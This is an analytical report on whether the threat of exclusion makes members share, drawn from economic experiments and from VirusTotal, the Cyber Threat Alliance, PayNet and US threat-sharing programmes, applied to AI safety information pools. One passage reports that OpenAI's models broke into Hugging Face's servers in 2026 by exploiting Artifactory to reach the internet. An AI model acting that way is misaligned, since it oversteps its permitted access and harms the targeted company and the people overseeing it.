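Voting someone out cost the remaining members more than the fee. The expelled players had been contributing a little over $6 a round on average, which was worth about $1.20 a round to each of the other members. If all the players had cared only about money, and had known this about one another, nobody would have voted to expel anyone. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that some people have other motives, such as annoyance at free-riders. This makes the threat more believable than it would be if everyone cared only about money, at least among individuals. Executives who answer to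 shareholders may be less willing to act on annoyance if it means giving up a rival's useful findings.

Contributions fell sharply in the last round, when no expulsion vote could follow. Evidently the players had contributed because they feared expulsion, and had not come to trust one another. A firm that planned to leave a safety pool soon would have much the same incentives as a player in the last round.

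Losing one member does little damage to a group of 16, but in the groups of six used in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005), each exclusion removed a sixth of the possible contributions. The 96 students played ten rounds with a vote on exclusion and ten without. Each player had 10 tokens a round, and each token put in the group account paid 0.6 to every member. Excluded players could never return, but still received 10 tokens a round.

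The groups voted out 33 of the 96 players, nine of them in the first round. After the early rounds, the remaining players contributed more than 80% of their tokens. Even counting excluded players as contributing nothing, the average was about 70%, while contributions in the ordinary game fell steeply. Average earnings also rose, though the statistical evidence for that was weaker. But the typical group lost two of its six members. The Frontier Model Forum also has six members, and losing two of them permanently would be a large loss to accept for better sharing among the other four.

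### Automatic exclusion

A group can also exclude people by rule, without a vote. Swope (2002), in *An Experimental Investigation of Excludable Public Goods*, required a minimum contribution for access. A player who gave less got nothing from the group account, only the return on the private alternative.

With a minimum, contributing pays only if enough other people do it. Suppose the 16-player game above had a minimum of $10. A player who contributes earns $2 for every contributor, including themselves, while a player who keeps the money earns $10. Contributing then pays more only if at least five others contribute. If the private account paid twice as much, at least ten others would have to contribute.

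Swope found that the minimum raised contributions in most cases, but it could reduce both contributions and total earnings when players failed to coordinate. Earnings could also fall when contributions rose, because excluding players from a non-rival good takes away their benefit without giving anyone else more. The results depended on the level of the minimum and the return on the private alternative. This is some evidence that a good outside option weakens the threat of exclusion, but the experiment does not isolate that effect, because a better private return also means players give up more by contributing.

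Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015), in *Excludability*, excluded whoever contributed least in each round instead of setting a minimum contribution. Their 272 students played 20 rounds in teams of four. Each student had 50 euro cents a round, and the experimenters doubled the money in the group account before dividing it. The lowest contributor got no share that round and kept only the money he or she had not contributed, but could receive a share again in the next round. If everyone contributed the same amount, nobody was excluded.

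This rule can be very harsh. A player who gives 45 cents while the other three give 50 ends up with 5 cents, and the others get 97.5 each. Players soon learned to avoid exclusion. They contributed 31% on average without the threat of exclusion and 88% with it, and total earnings rose from 65% to 83% of the maximum. Contributions were still high in the last round, at 97%, because the penalty applied within the same round.

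When the experimenters also divided the excluded player's share among the others, contributions reached 97% and earnings 99%. A safety pool can't redistribute an excluded firm's share in this way, because information is non-rival and excluding one firm leaves no more of it for the others.

In one of Croson and colleagues' other games, the group's return depended on the lowest contribution rather than the average. Exclusion made no significant difference overall in this game, and earnings stayed at 52% of the maximum. High contributors avoided exclusion but still got a poor return, so many of them contributed less. Some of the benefits of AI safety may work like this, since a careless firm's accidents can still affect the members of a pool after they have excluded that firm.

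In another game, only the highest contribution counted. Exclusion raised contributions from 35% to 99%, but earnings rose only from 81% to 86%, because contributions beyond the first full one added nothing. A pool that made every member report the same jailbreak would similarly waste effort.

### Letting excluded players return

In *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma* (Solda and Villeval, 2020), 208 people played in groups of four for 20 rounds. The group account started each round with 20 units per active member, and players decided how much to take out. Two votes were enough to exclude someone. An excluded player got 10 units a round while excluded and then returned to the same group.

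Players who faced no threat took an average of 16.9 of their 20 units. When exclusion lasted one round they took 10.1, and when it lasted three rounds they took 5.0. Longer exclusion deterred more free-riding, as the sharing condition predicts. Groups also excluded fewer members under the longer penalty, about 0.3 a round compared with 0.9 under the shorter one.

The threat of exclusion did not significantly raise average earnings across all players, which were 21.9 units a round without exclusion, 21.6 with the one-round penalty and 22.6 with the three-round penalty. Players who were in the group at the time earned more, averaging 24.8 and 26.2 units under the one-round and three-round penalties respectively. Most of the benefit went to cooperative players, and those serving a penalty were worse off.

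Solda and Villeval also let some groups vote on how long each exclusion should last. In those groups, long exclusions lost much of their advantage over short ones in disciplining returning players, and they provoked relatively more retaliation. This is another reason to fix penalties in a pool's membership contract.

Levy (2019), in *Two strikes and you are out!*, compared immediate exclusion with many organisations' practice of giving a warning, or "strike", first. The experiment used 102 students in groups of six. Each player received 10 francs a round, and excluded players kept this income but could not rejoin the game. Players contributed 6.3 francs on average before receiving a strike and 7.3 afterwards. Both exclusion rules raised contributions above those in the game without exclusion, but groups contributed more under immediate exclusion, because under the other rule a player without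 a strike could not yet be excluded.

The warnings did not keep groups together either. Average group size was 4.6 with strikes and 5.1 without, and the two rules did not differ significantly in how often groups excluded people. Warnings had worked well in the experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, where the next vote could always expel the player. A pool that wants to warn its members first should probably keep the power to exclude them immediately.

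Enforcement can also cost more than it brings in. Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2019), in *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, studied 460 students who played in groups of five for four phases of five rounds each. Excluded players kept their 10 tokens a round and rejoined at the next phase. Before each phase, some groups could choose whether to allow exclusion.

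In the groups that could adopt exclusion for free, contributions averaged 41% without it and 76% with it. Average earnings, including those of excluded players, rose from 14.1 to 15.7 tokens. Other groups had to give up a fifth of everyone's endowment to adopt the rule. Their contributions still reached 74%, but their average earnings fell from 14.1 to 12.4 tokens. A safety pool that spent heavily on audits and lawyers could likewise get its members to share more but leave them worse off.

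Only 37% of players voted for the free exclusion rule at first, but 80% did by the last phase. Firms that reject a penalty when a pool starts might likewise accept it after a period of free-riding. Dannenberg and colleagues also imposed the same rules on other groups without a vote. Those groups contributed slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What excluded players had left

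The table shows a player's income per round in the six experiments whose payoffs are easiest to compare. Each row uses that experiment's own currency and assumes a full group. The row for Croson and colleagues shows the game in which the average contribution counted, and the row for Dannenberg and colleagues shows the game with the free rule.

| Experiment | Everyone contributes fully | Nobody contributes | After exclusion | Length of exclusion |
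| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cinyabuguma and colleagues | 32 | 10 | About 5 | Rest of the game |
| Maier-Rigaud and colleagues | 36 | 10 | 10 | Rest of the game |
| Croson and colleagues | 100 | 50 | Money not contributed, at most 50 | One round |
| Solda and Villeval | 32 | 20 | 10 | One to three rounds |
| Levy | 24 | 10 | 10 | Rest of the game |
| Dannenberg and colleagues | 20 | 10 | 10 | Rest of the phase |

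The outside option in the sharing condition includes only substitutes for the pool, and excluded players in four of these experiments got none. The 10 tokens an excluded player keeps are not a substitute, because they were the player's own from the start. An AI firm that loses access to a pool likewise keeps its engineers, its products and its own findings.

The other two experiments, by Cinyabuguma and colleagues and by Solda and Villeval, imposed an even harsher penalty by halving the excluded player's own income, so their results combine the effect of exclusion with that of a fine. Players expelled from the 16-player game could still contribute in a second group, but most soon stopped. Each dollar contributed returned 20 cents to each member, so a group gained from contributions only if it had at least six members, and the second group had too few.

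Exclusion would be a much weaker threat in these games if excluded players had a good substitute for the group. In the experiment by Maier-Rigaud and colleagues, a player in a fully cooperative group earned 36 tokens a round and an excluded player earned 10. If excluded players could have earned another 26 tokens a round elsewhere, they would have lost nothing by being excluded.

The closest evidence on players with a real alternative comes from an experiment on voluntary exit, *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options* (Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener, 2015). Players worked in pairs, and in each round each player chose between a joint project and a solo one. Luck partly determined whether a project succeeded, and neither partner could see the other's effort. Players could not exclude each other, and a player who left still had the solo project.

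When leaving was easy, many pairs broke up even though they would have earned more together. One reason was that players overestimated how likely their partner was to leave. Easy exit did not make the surviving pairs cooperate more, and overall earnings were higher when leaving was hard. Firms with good substitutes might similarly abandon a safety pool before anyone could exclude them, especially if they expected others to leave.

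### From students to AI firms

The stakes in these games were small. Subjects in the experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues earned about $25 for a session of more than an hour and a half. More importantly, contributing was always fairly cheap compared with what a player stood to lose. In the six experiments in the table, after subtracting a player's own share of the return, contributing everything cost the player at most half of what full contributions from the others were worth to him or her. Many routine safety findings may also be fairly cheap for a firm to share compared with what it gets from the pool. But a finding that could lead to a lawsuit may cost a firm far more to share than it gets from the pool in a year, and these experiments did not test contributions of that kind.

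Free-riding was also easy to see in the experiments, because each person's exact contribution was known to the players or the computer, and everyone knew how much each person could have given. But in a safety pool, it is hard to tell whether a silent firm has anything to report.

The threat of exclusion can still increase cooperation when information is poor. Solda and Villeval describe an experiment by Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues in which a manager could replace team members but had only noisy information about their work. The threat of replacement made people cooperate more, provided the manager kept it up permanently. However, Gaudeul and colleagues cite several experiments with noisy information in which players punished cooperative partners almost as often as free-riders. A pool that made this mistake would exclude firms that were sharing honestly.

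The players within each group had the same endowment and the same payoffs, so the group lost the same amount whichever full contributor it excluded. Croson and colleagues caution that exclusion may work less well when people differ.

AI firms differ a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six firms make 20 equally useful findings a quarter, with one large developer making ten and the other five firms making two each. If the pool excludes a small firm, that firm loses access to 18 findings and each remaining member loses access to two. If the pool excludes the large developer, it and every other member each lose access to ten. Exclusion therefore penalizes the large developer least, and excluding it deprives the other members of the most findings.

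## Did non-contributors start sharing when real pools cut them off?

Cybersecurity companies and business lenders have run pools with contribution rules for years, and they have much more at stake than the students in the experiments did. The best-documented case of a pool cutting off free-riders is VirusTotal, a file-checking service that Google owns.

### The VirusTotal rule

Anyone can send VirusTotal a suspicious file and see which of several dozen antivirus scanners flag it as malicious. The companies that supply the scanners get copies of new malware in return, which helps them improve their products. In 2016 the service was 12 years old and received about 400,000 potentially dangerous files a day.

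Security companies could also pay for bulk access to samples, which are the files themselves, and ratings (also called verdicts), which are each scanner's judgement of whether a file is malicious. A company's software could query VirusTotal for ratings automatically through an API, and the company didn't have to supply a scanner of its own. A start-up could therefore look up its customers' files on VirusTotal and present the answers as its own work. Executives on both sides of the later dispute told Reuters that some companies relied on the database completely, according to Firstpost's *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016).

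This angered the older antivirus companies, whose scanners produced the ratings. Some of the newer firms were worth $1 billion or more, and some told customers that traditional antivirus was dead. Luis Corrons of PandaLabs, the research arm of an older company, complained in SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry* that newcomers were taking advantage of the products they were calling dead. Many executives at older companies pressed VirusTotal to act, including Raimund Genes, the chief technology officer of Trend Micro.

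On 4 May 2016, VirusTotal announced in *Maintaining a healthy community* that scanning companies would have to add their scanners to its public website to receive other companies' ratings through the API. New scanners would also need a certification or independent review that followed the standards of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body.

A company that refused to contribute lost only bulk access to other companies' judgements, so it had to work out for itself which files were malicious. It could still get the file samples, and members of the public could still check files on the website, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry* reported.

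VirusTotal also had little reason to back down. A pool may hesitate to expel a firm that shares most of its findings, but these companies supplied no ratings, so VirusTotal lost none by cutting them off. Keeping them could have driven away the older companies, and without their scanners VirusTotal would have had no service to offer. SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars*, published a few months later, reports that VirusTotal had become increasingly worried that the older companies would withdraw.

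### How the companies responded

VirusTotal did not name the companies it was cutting off. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the rule would affect some smaller companies and three well-known newer firms, Cylance, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike.

SentinelOne, another newer firm, acknowledged that it had lost the ratings against its will. Its chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, called the change "a step back". SentinelOne's main product watched programs as they ran, while VirusTotal's scanners inspected files without running them. The company said it had offered to find a way to connect the two systems but heard nothing back until the dispute became public. It also told its customers that the rule was a "non-event". VirusTotal had been one of seven data suppliers for a secondary feature, and SentinelOne had already replaced it with another.

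Palo Alto Networks (2016) likewise stated on 9 May that the change did not affect its customers or their protection. It would still get all the file samples, and it used its own analysis system, WildFire, to decide which were malicious. Cylance said it had given up the ratings two weeks earlier, after deciding not to share its technology. CrowdStrike was negotiating with VirusTotal and had not yet lost access.

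If SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were right, they had good outside options and exclusion should have had little effect on them. But any security company in their position had a commercial reason to reassure its customers. Andreas Marx, who ran the testing firm AV-TEST, predicted that companies losing the ratings would detect less malware. Jon Miller of Cylance went further, saying that many newer products were "simply not functioning right now", though he declined to say which. Neither gave Reuters any figures.

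All four companies eventually added scanners, as did Invincea, another newer firm. The dates in the table come from announcements by VirusTotal (2016) and from its *Malware analysis sandbox aggregation* (2017), a page that also includes earlier posts.

| Company | Date VirusTotal announced its scanner | Time since the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike | 25 August 2016 | Nearly 4 months |
| Invincea | 26 August 2016 | Nearly 4 months |
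| Palo Alto Networks | 7 March 2017 | 10 months |
| SentinelOne | 15 March 2017 | 10 months |
| Cylance | 6 July 2017 | 14 months |

Other newer companies, including Endgame, Webroot and Cybereason, joined during 2017. According to SecurityWeek, every scanner on VirusTotal at the start of 2016 came from an older company.

### Did the rule cause this?

VirusTotal applied the rule to every scanning company on the same day, so no similar companies kept access to the ratings without contributing. It would help to know how many newer firms were already preparing to add scanners before May 2016, or what happened at a comparable service that left its ratings open. Without such a comparison, the best evidence is what each company did and when.

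The evidence that the rule led a company to share is strongest for CrowdStrike. In its announcement, CrowdStrike (2016) said it had worked with VirusTotal for the previous three months, so the work began within weeks of the rule. The rule very probably explains why CrowdStrike joined that summer, because it was negotiating to keep its access at the time.

Invincea joined just as quickly, but its founder, Anup Ghosh, gave different reasons. He told SecurityWeek that Invincea benefited from training its software on VirusTotal's huge malware collection, and that it was unfair for newer companies to use the service while disparaging the firms that kept it going. Invincea (2016) also advertised its scanner as the first of the newer kind to identify which family a piece of malware belonged to. A public listing was good publicity for a young company, so Invincea might have wanted one anyway.

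SentinelOne may instead have joined VirusTotal when it did because it finally had a scanner the site could use. In February 2017 it announced one, an engine that inspected files without running them (SentinelOne, 2017), and five weeks later that engine was on VirusTotal (SentinelOne, *Deepening threat intelligence*). The company had said all along that it was willing to contribute. In terms of the sharing condition, the new engine would have lowered its sharing cost.

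Palo Alto Networks' decision to join is harder to explain. If losing the ratings really had no impact, the company did not join to get them back. When it added its scanner, Palo Alto Networks (2017) repeated that it did not rely on anyone else's verdicts and listed continued access to samples as one benefit. But the rule had never cut off samples. Perhaps the company worried that VirusTotal would restrict those next, or the ratings mattered more than it had admitted. It may also have wanted to stop rivals from calling it a freeloader. As more of the newer firms joined, SecurityWeek expected the remaining outsiders to find it increasingly hard to justify staying out.

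Cylance took 14 months to start sharing, and by then it had gone without the ratings for even longer. A company that badly needed them would probably have started sooner.

The rule therefore seems to have brought in at least one important contributor quickly, and probably added to the pressure on the others. The record doesn't show how many would have joined without it. The publicity may have mattered as much as the lost data, because the rule opened a private arrangement to public questions about which companies were using their competitors' work without contributing.

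The companies also kept some of their most valuable technology private while meeting the requirement. Palo Alto Networks built a scanner for VirusTotal that compared Windows files with the company's list of known malware, but kept WildFire to itself. CrowdStrike supplied the engine it used as a first line of defence, but not the tools that track how an attacker behaves once inside a network. An AI firm facing a contribution rule could likewise share its routine jailbreaks and withhold what it had learned about a new model's dangerous capabilities.

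VirusTotal has kept the policy. The access packages it introduced in October 2025 exclude security vendors that contribute no detections, in line with its 2016 commitment (VirusTotal, 2025). It now also rewards companies that do contribute with continuous access to its data feeds, priority support, early access to new features and discounts that depend on how much they contribute.

### A minimum contribution, measured in points

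A company's only decision with VirusTotal is whether to add its scanner, whereas the Cyber Threat Alliance measures what its members contribute every day. Four competing security companies, Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, started the alliance informally in 2014. They made it a formal organisation in February 2017, when Cisco and Check Point joined as founding members.

The alliance's members share observables, which are things a defender can look for, such as a malicious file or the web address it contacts. They also share context, such as which group probably sent the file and which industry it was aimed at. Michael Daniel, the alliance's first president, explained the scoring in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share*. In 2017, members earned five points for an observable new to the alliance and ten for each piece of context, and every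 member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day.

A member could reach that total with 2,000 new observables and no context, or with about 286 if it attached three pieces of context to each. The scoring therefore encouraged members to explain what they sent, although any points system also tempts members to pad their submissions with junk.

According to the Cyber Threat Alliance's *Threat intelligence sharing in practice* (2022), members that score above the threshold get access to all the shared data. Michael Sikorski of Palo Alto Networks, who had just joined the alliance's board, wrote in the company's *We Can't Do It Alone* (2023) that the alliance did not allow free riders or let companies buy access ("pay-to-play").

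Because the rule is based on a score, the other members don't have to vote against a competitor or decide whether they can do without it. Exclusion would also hurt a company quickly. Each member keeps its own copy of the database, which in 2017 updated every five minutes by default. A company that lost access would keep its old data but get no updates, and the old data would soon lose much of its value because attackers often change their web addresses and files.

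The alliance had 12 contributing members in 2017, and another 20 or 30 were joining. By 2023 its members were sharing about 11 million observables a month, with an average of three pieces of context each. If all the observables were new, they would have been worth 385 million points on the 2017 scale, enough to meet the minimum for more than 1,200 members. The alliance may have changed its scoring since 2017, but the minimum probably explains little of this volume, and at least some members must share far more than they have to.

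The alliance is good evidence that competitors can sustain a contribution rule, but weak evidence that such a rule gets free-riders to contribute. Its founders wanted to share before any formal organisation required it, and companies that don't want to share have no reason to apply. Neither Daniel nor Sikorski describes a member that fell below the minimum, lost access and then began to contribute.

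Some of the alliance's most useful work also falls outside the points. During the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software spread rapidly around the world, many defenders were searching for the emails they assumed had carried it. The alliance brought its members' analysts together, and they quickly found that none of them had seen any such emails. An algorithm can count files and addresses, but an analyst's willingness to tell competitors what she hasn't found would be hard to score. Sikorski credits this joint effort with saving each member 24 to 48 hours of analysis.

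### A pool without a minimum

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched a similar exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), in 2016. Government agencies and private organisations use it to exchange indicators, which are much the same as the alliance's observables. Participants can receive indicators without contributing any.

AIS grew at first. DHS OIG (2020), a report by the department's inspector general, found that the number of participants and the volume of indicators had risen since the launch, but that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information, partly because few participants were sending indicators in. DHS OIG (2022) found much the same pattern for 2019 and 2020. The number of federal participants had grown by more than 15% and the number of others by 13%, but quality had still improved little.

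Participation in AIS then fell by 56%, from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to inspector general figures reported by The Record. The number of indicators shared through AIS dropped by 93% over the same period. In 2025 the inspector general recommended that CISA decide whether to continue the programme after 30 September of that year (DHS OIG, 2025).

The inspector general attributed most of the drop in AIS indicators to one important federal agency, which stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns. The inspector general also pointed to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that produced data. Comparing the AIS figures with the alliance's therefore doesn't show that AIS failed because it tolerated free-riding.

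A contribution rule would probably not have kept that agency from leaving. It left because it thought sharing had become risky. Like the large developer in the earlier example, it also had little to lose from being cut off, since it was supplying most of the indicators itself.

The fall in participants suggests that many of them placed little value on the pool. Nobody required them to contribute, so they could have stayed and read the indicators with little effort. If more than half the participants were willing to give up that access, threatening to remove it would not have persuaded many of them to share.

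The two exchanges also differ in who can belong. The alliance consists of security companies that collect malware as part of their business, while AIS was open to organisations that might have had little to report. A minimum of 10,000 points a day would have shut out many of those organisations without producing more data.

### Lenders that stayed outside a credit bureau

The best statistical evidence on whether exclusion from a pool pushes firms to share comes from business lending. Before 2001, American companies that financed trucks, copiers and other equipment kept their customers' repayment records private, so they often lent to small businesses without knowing whether those businesses had repaid similar loans from other lenders. PayNet, a credit bureau founded that year, offered to pool the records.

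To see other lenders' files on PayNet, a lender must share all its own past, present and future files. PayNet takes the records directly from each member's internal systems, audits them, and checks them against public filings and other lenders' data. It excludes lenders that misreport. Members buy files one at a time and cannot download them in bulk, so a lender can't join, copy the archive and leave.

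Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2021), in *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022), studied 218 lenders that joined PayNet between 2001 and 2014, including eight of the ten largest in the market. The data cover 20,000 randomly chosen borrowers and more than 400,000 loans and leases. Members had to hand over their old records, so the researchers could see what each lender had done in the years before it joined.

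They used this to find out what happened to lenders that had not yet joined the bureau. Suppose a haulage company borrows from lenders A and B. Lender A joins in 2005 and lender B in 2009. From 2005, other members can see how reliably the company has repaid lender A and can offer the company a better deal. They wanted to know whether this makes lender B more likely to lose the company as a customer between 2005 and 2009.

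Lenders that stay out may be badly run or operate in declining markets, so simply comparing them with members could mislead. Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland therefore compared borrowers of the same non-member in the same quarter, some with files already in the bureau and some without. They also controlled for lasting differences between borrowers.

Once another lender had shared a borrower's file, the borrower's chance of leaving the non-member in a given quarter rose by 0.7 percentage points. About 3% of borrowers normally left each quarter, so this was a relative increase of nearly 25%. If a lender starts with 100 borrowers and loses 3% of those remaining each quarter, it has about 54 left after five years. If it loses 3.7%, it has about 47.

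Part of this effect may come from businesses that were already planning to leave their old lender, because a borrower's file also enters the bureau when the borrower takes out a first loan with an existing member. But the results for whole lenders show a similar pattern. When the number of bureau members in a non-member's markets doubled, the non-member's share of those markets fell by about an eighth. The proportion of its borrowers who left each quarter rose by 0.5 percentage points, and so did its rate of late payment.

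The rise in late payments shows that the outsiders were losing businesses with good credit records, which benefit when other lenders can see those records. After their files entered the bureau, borrowers who had never been more than 30 days late received 8.6% more credit, and the rest received 9.7% less.

These losses led lenders to join the bureau. Liberti and colleagues found that lenders joined sooner when more of their competitors in the same markets were already members, and that the effect was stronger for lenders that were losing borrowers at a higher rate. Citibank had predicted this in 2002, when it compared the bureau to a network of cash machines and argued that banks that joined would have an advantage over those that didn't.

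The study includes only lenders that joined PayNet by 2014, because PayNet has no records from the others. It can therefore explain why some lenders joined earlier than others, but it cannot show what proportion of all lenders joined because of the pressure. Two of the ten largest had not joined by the end of the period.

### Why some lenders waited

A lender with good private information gave up an advantage by joining PayNet. If it alone knew which local builders paid on time, it could keep them as customers without offering the lowest price. Once it shared their records, every other member could see which builders to pursue.

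The researchers measured this protection by how often borrowers in a market changed lenders. Where few did, what the existing lenders knew probably protected them well. Lenders in markets with more switching had less to lose and joined earlier. One standard deviation more switching brought joining forward by 1.5 years, compared with an average wait of 5.2 years.

The markets a lender might want to enter had the opposite effect. If borrowers there rarely changed lenders, a newcomer had trouble telling a promising applicant from one that everyone else had turned down. The bureau's files let it tell them apart. Lenders considering such markets joined sooner. Those whose potential markets had one standard deviation more switching waited 1.6 years longer to join. After joining, lenders entered 20% more new markets a year.

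Lenders that had entered more new markets without the bureau's help joined it later, as the sharing condition predicts for firms with a good outside option.

Large lenders tended to join early, although they had the most data of their own. They operated in many regions and relied on statistical models, which improve with more data. Small specialists, whose advantage was their detailed knowledge of particular borrowers, joined later. Among lenders of similar overall size, those with a large share of their markets also joined later. A firm's resources alone therefore don't reliably predict whether it will resist a pool. It also matters whether the firm can use other firms' data and how much of its profit depends on keeping its own data private.

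The first members took the greatest risk because they shared their records without knowing what they would get in return. Only 23 of the 218 lenders joined in the first two years. Wells Fargo, one of the large lenders that backed the bureau, said that "somebody has to take a leap of faith" because nothing would happen if everyone waited. PayNet faced the same tipping point as in the six-firm example, and a few large firms got it past that point by contributing first.

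### Losing access and losing customers

VirusTotal, the Cyber Threat Alliance and PayNet had valuable material to withhold, because large companies had supplied it before most others joined. They also asked for contributions that a computer could collect or count. Once a company adds a scanner to VirusTotal, the scanner rates every file that comes in, including those it gets embarrassingly wrong. A PayNet member's bad loans reach the bureau along with its good ones. Companies in these two pools don't have to decide each time whether to report something.

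Most safety findings, by contrast, are shared only if somebody at an AI firm notices a failure, writes it up and gets permission to send it, and a lawyer can stop the process at any stage. A pool could work more like PayNet by asking for regular data, such as the results of a fixed set of tests on every new model, but it would still miss whatever the tests did not cover.

PayNet's members also used the shared files to take customers from lenders outside the pool, a kind of loss that a safety pool might not cause. Outsiders also found it harder to judge new applicants without other lenders' files, but losing customers would have hurt even a lender that never wanted to see those files. As a lender's best borrowers left, it had fewer customers to protect by keeping its records private, so it had less to lose by joining.

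Exclusion can work even on a firm with a good substitute for the information if the firm also loses customers. If an outsider loses business worth 5 per period to members, its outside option falls from 9 to 4. In the earlier table, that change raised the highest sharing cost the firm would accept from 0.8 to 4.9.

There is little evidence of such an effect at VirusTotal. Marx's prediction implied that companies without the ratings would do worse in independent tests, which might have cost them sales. A missing scanner could also have made buyers suspicious. But nobody in the dispute produced figures showing that customers had left.

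Members of a safety pool would have even more trouble winning customers from outsiders. A lender can use a rival's borrower file to decide whom to approach and how much to offer, while a warning about a jailbreak helps a developer fix its own model but doesn't identify another developer's customers. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members use shared information also rule out much of the competitive advantage that drew lenders into PayNet. Outsiders would lose business mainly if customers cared about membership, for example if banks and hospitals refused to buy models from nonmembers.

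## What if the excluded firm can build its own substitute?

A firm that loses access to a safety pool will look for a substitute. Palo Alto Networks, for example, used its own analysis system after VirusTotal stopped giving it ratings. The sharing condition treats the outside option, w, as fixed, but a firm can often raise it by spending money, and can start before it is excluded.

An AI firm has several possible substitutes. It can hire more people to attack its own models, write its own tests for dangerous abilities, and build its own filters and monitoring software. Security companies sell many of the same things. Published research and open tools such as Garak and PyRIT are available to everyone. Confidential findings also leak, because engineers change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. The firm can also join a rival pool or start one.

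A firm with enough money and engineers can rebuild tests, filters and monitoring tools alone, because it can try them out on its own models. But it can't learn about other firms' incidents this way. Anthropic, for example, can't find out what one of Google's agents did last week by testing its own models.

On its own, a firm also can't detect attackers who spread their work across several platforms. If a group sends 50 suspicious requests to each of six companies, only someone who sees all 300 can recognise a campaign. A security company that works for several developers might notice it, if its contracts let it use what it learns from one client to protect another. Research papers and leaks usually come too late to help with a current attack.

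After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, each company held information that the other needed. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the intruder had done on its servers, but it did not know which model was behind the attack when it first disclosed it. OpenAI supplied that answer five days later. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, points out that OpenAI also named Artifactory as the software its models had exploited to reach the internet. Hugging Face's long technical report had mentioned only the type of software. OpenAI reportedly did not realise that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

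### What a substitute does to the threat

The model from earlier can include a substitute. Suppose an excluded firm pays K at once to start building one, which takes k periods. The firm gets its old outside option, w₀, until the substitute is ready, and a better one, w₁, after that.

As before, the pool value v is 10 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Let w₀ be 4 and w₁ be 9, and suppose the substitute costs 10 and takes two periods to build, or six months if a period is three months. For simplicity, the example leaves out the sharing cost at first.

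Without a substitute, permanent exclusion costs the firm v − w₀ = 6 in every period from the next one on. That is worth 6 × 0.9/0.1 = 54 today. If the firm builds the substitute, its loss has three parts:

- It pays K = 10 today.
- It loses 6 in each of the next two periods, which is worth 6 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 10.26 today.
- From the third period on it loses only v − w₁ = 1 per period, which is worth 0.729/0.1 = 7.29 today.

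The total is 27.55, or about 27.6. In general,

loss = K + (v − w₀)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) + (v − w₁)δᵏ⁺¹/(1 − δ)

The substitute cuts the penalty roughly in half, even after the firm has paid for it. The firm would have paid up to about 36.5 for the substitute, which gives it 5 more per period from the third period on.

If the pool later readmits the firm and catches it withholding again, the threat of exclusion is much weaker. The firm has already spent K on its substitute and no longer has to wait for it, so under permanent exclusion it now loses 1 per period, a present value of 9.

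The highest sharing cost the firm will accept therefore falls. With a detection probability of 0.5, and allowing for the sharing costs an excluded firm avoids, this maximum is 4.9 if the firm can't build a substitute, 2.5 if it can, and 0.8 once it has one.

The next table changes one feature of the substitute at a time.

| Substitute | Loss from the first exclusion | Loss from exclusion once the substitute exists |
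| --- | --- | --- |
| None available | 54 | Not applicable |
| Costs 10, takes 2 periods, raises w to 9 | 27.6 | 9 |
| Costs 20 instead of 10 | 37.6 | 9 |
| Takes 6 periods instead of 2 | 40.1 | 9 |
| Raises w to 6 instead of 9 | 49.4 | 36 |

If a substitute is expensive or slow to build, that protects the pool only until a firm has built one. The pool's lasting protection comes from information outsiders can't copy, mostly about other firms' incidents. Substitutes do need upkeep, however, since a filter trained on last year's jailbreaks will miss many of this year's. A firm that stops maintaining its substitute gradually becomes dependent on the pool again.

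A firm can also build its substitute while it is still a member. Suppose sharing each finding costs the firm 2.4. That is below the limit of 2.5, so the threat of exclusion should keep it sharing. But the firm could pay 10 now to build the substitute, share as usual for two periods (six months), appearing cooperative to the other members, and then withhold everything. From then on, withholding until it is caught and then using the substitute is worth 91.8, compared with 76 for sharing forever. That gain of 15.8 is two periods away, so it is worth 12.8 today, which is more than the substitute costs.

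A shorter exclusion gives a firm less reason to build a substitute. If the pool readmits the firm after five periods, the firm can use the substitute in only three of them. That saves it about 9.9, slightly less than the 10 it costs to build. A firm that intends to return therefore does not build one, loses about 22.1, and comes back as dependent on the pool as before.

The penalty works only on a firm that loses little by sharing its findings. If sharing loses the firm more than about 1 per period, membership is worth less than the 9 it could get outside with the substitute, so it does better to build the substitute and never return.

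### Britain and New Zealand

Governments have faced the same choice after losing access to an ally's secrets. Britain began work on an atomic bomb in 1941 and merged its project into the American-led Manhattan Project in 1943. According to the UK government's *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, the American McMahon Act of 1946 ended this collaboration.

Britain then built its own bomb and tested it off the west coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, six years after the Act, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. Some of Britain's scientists had worked on the wartime project, so they did not have to start from nothing. An AI firm that leaves a pool likewise keeps what its engineers have learned.

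Britain's substitute was far from complete. The United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb a month later, while Britain had only ten atomic bombs in 1955 and did not successfully test a hydrogen bomb until November 1957. The British government kept trying to restore the nuclear partnership throughout this period, which suggests that exclusion was still a considerable disadvantage.

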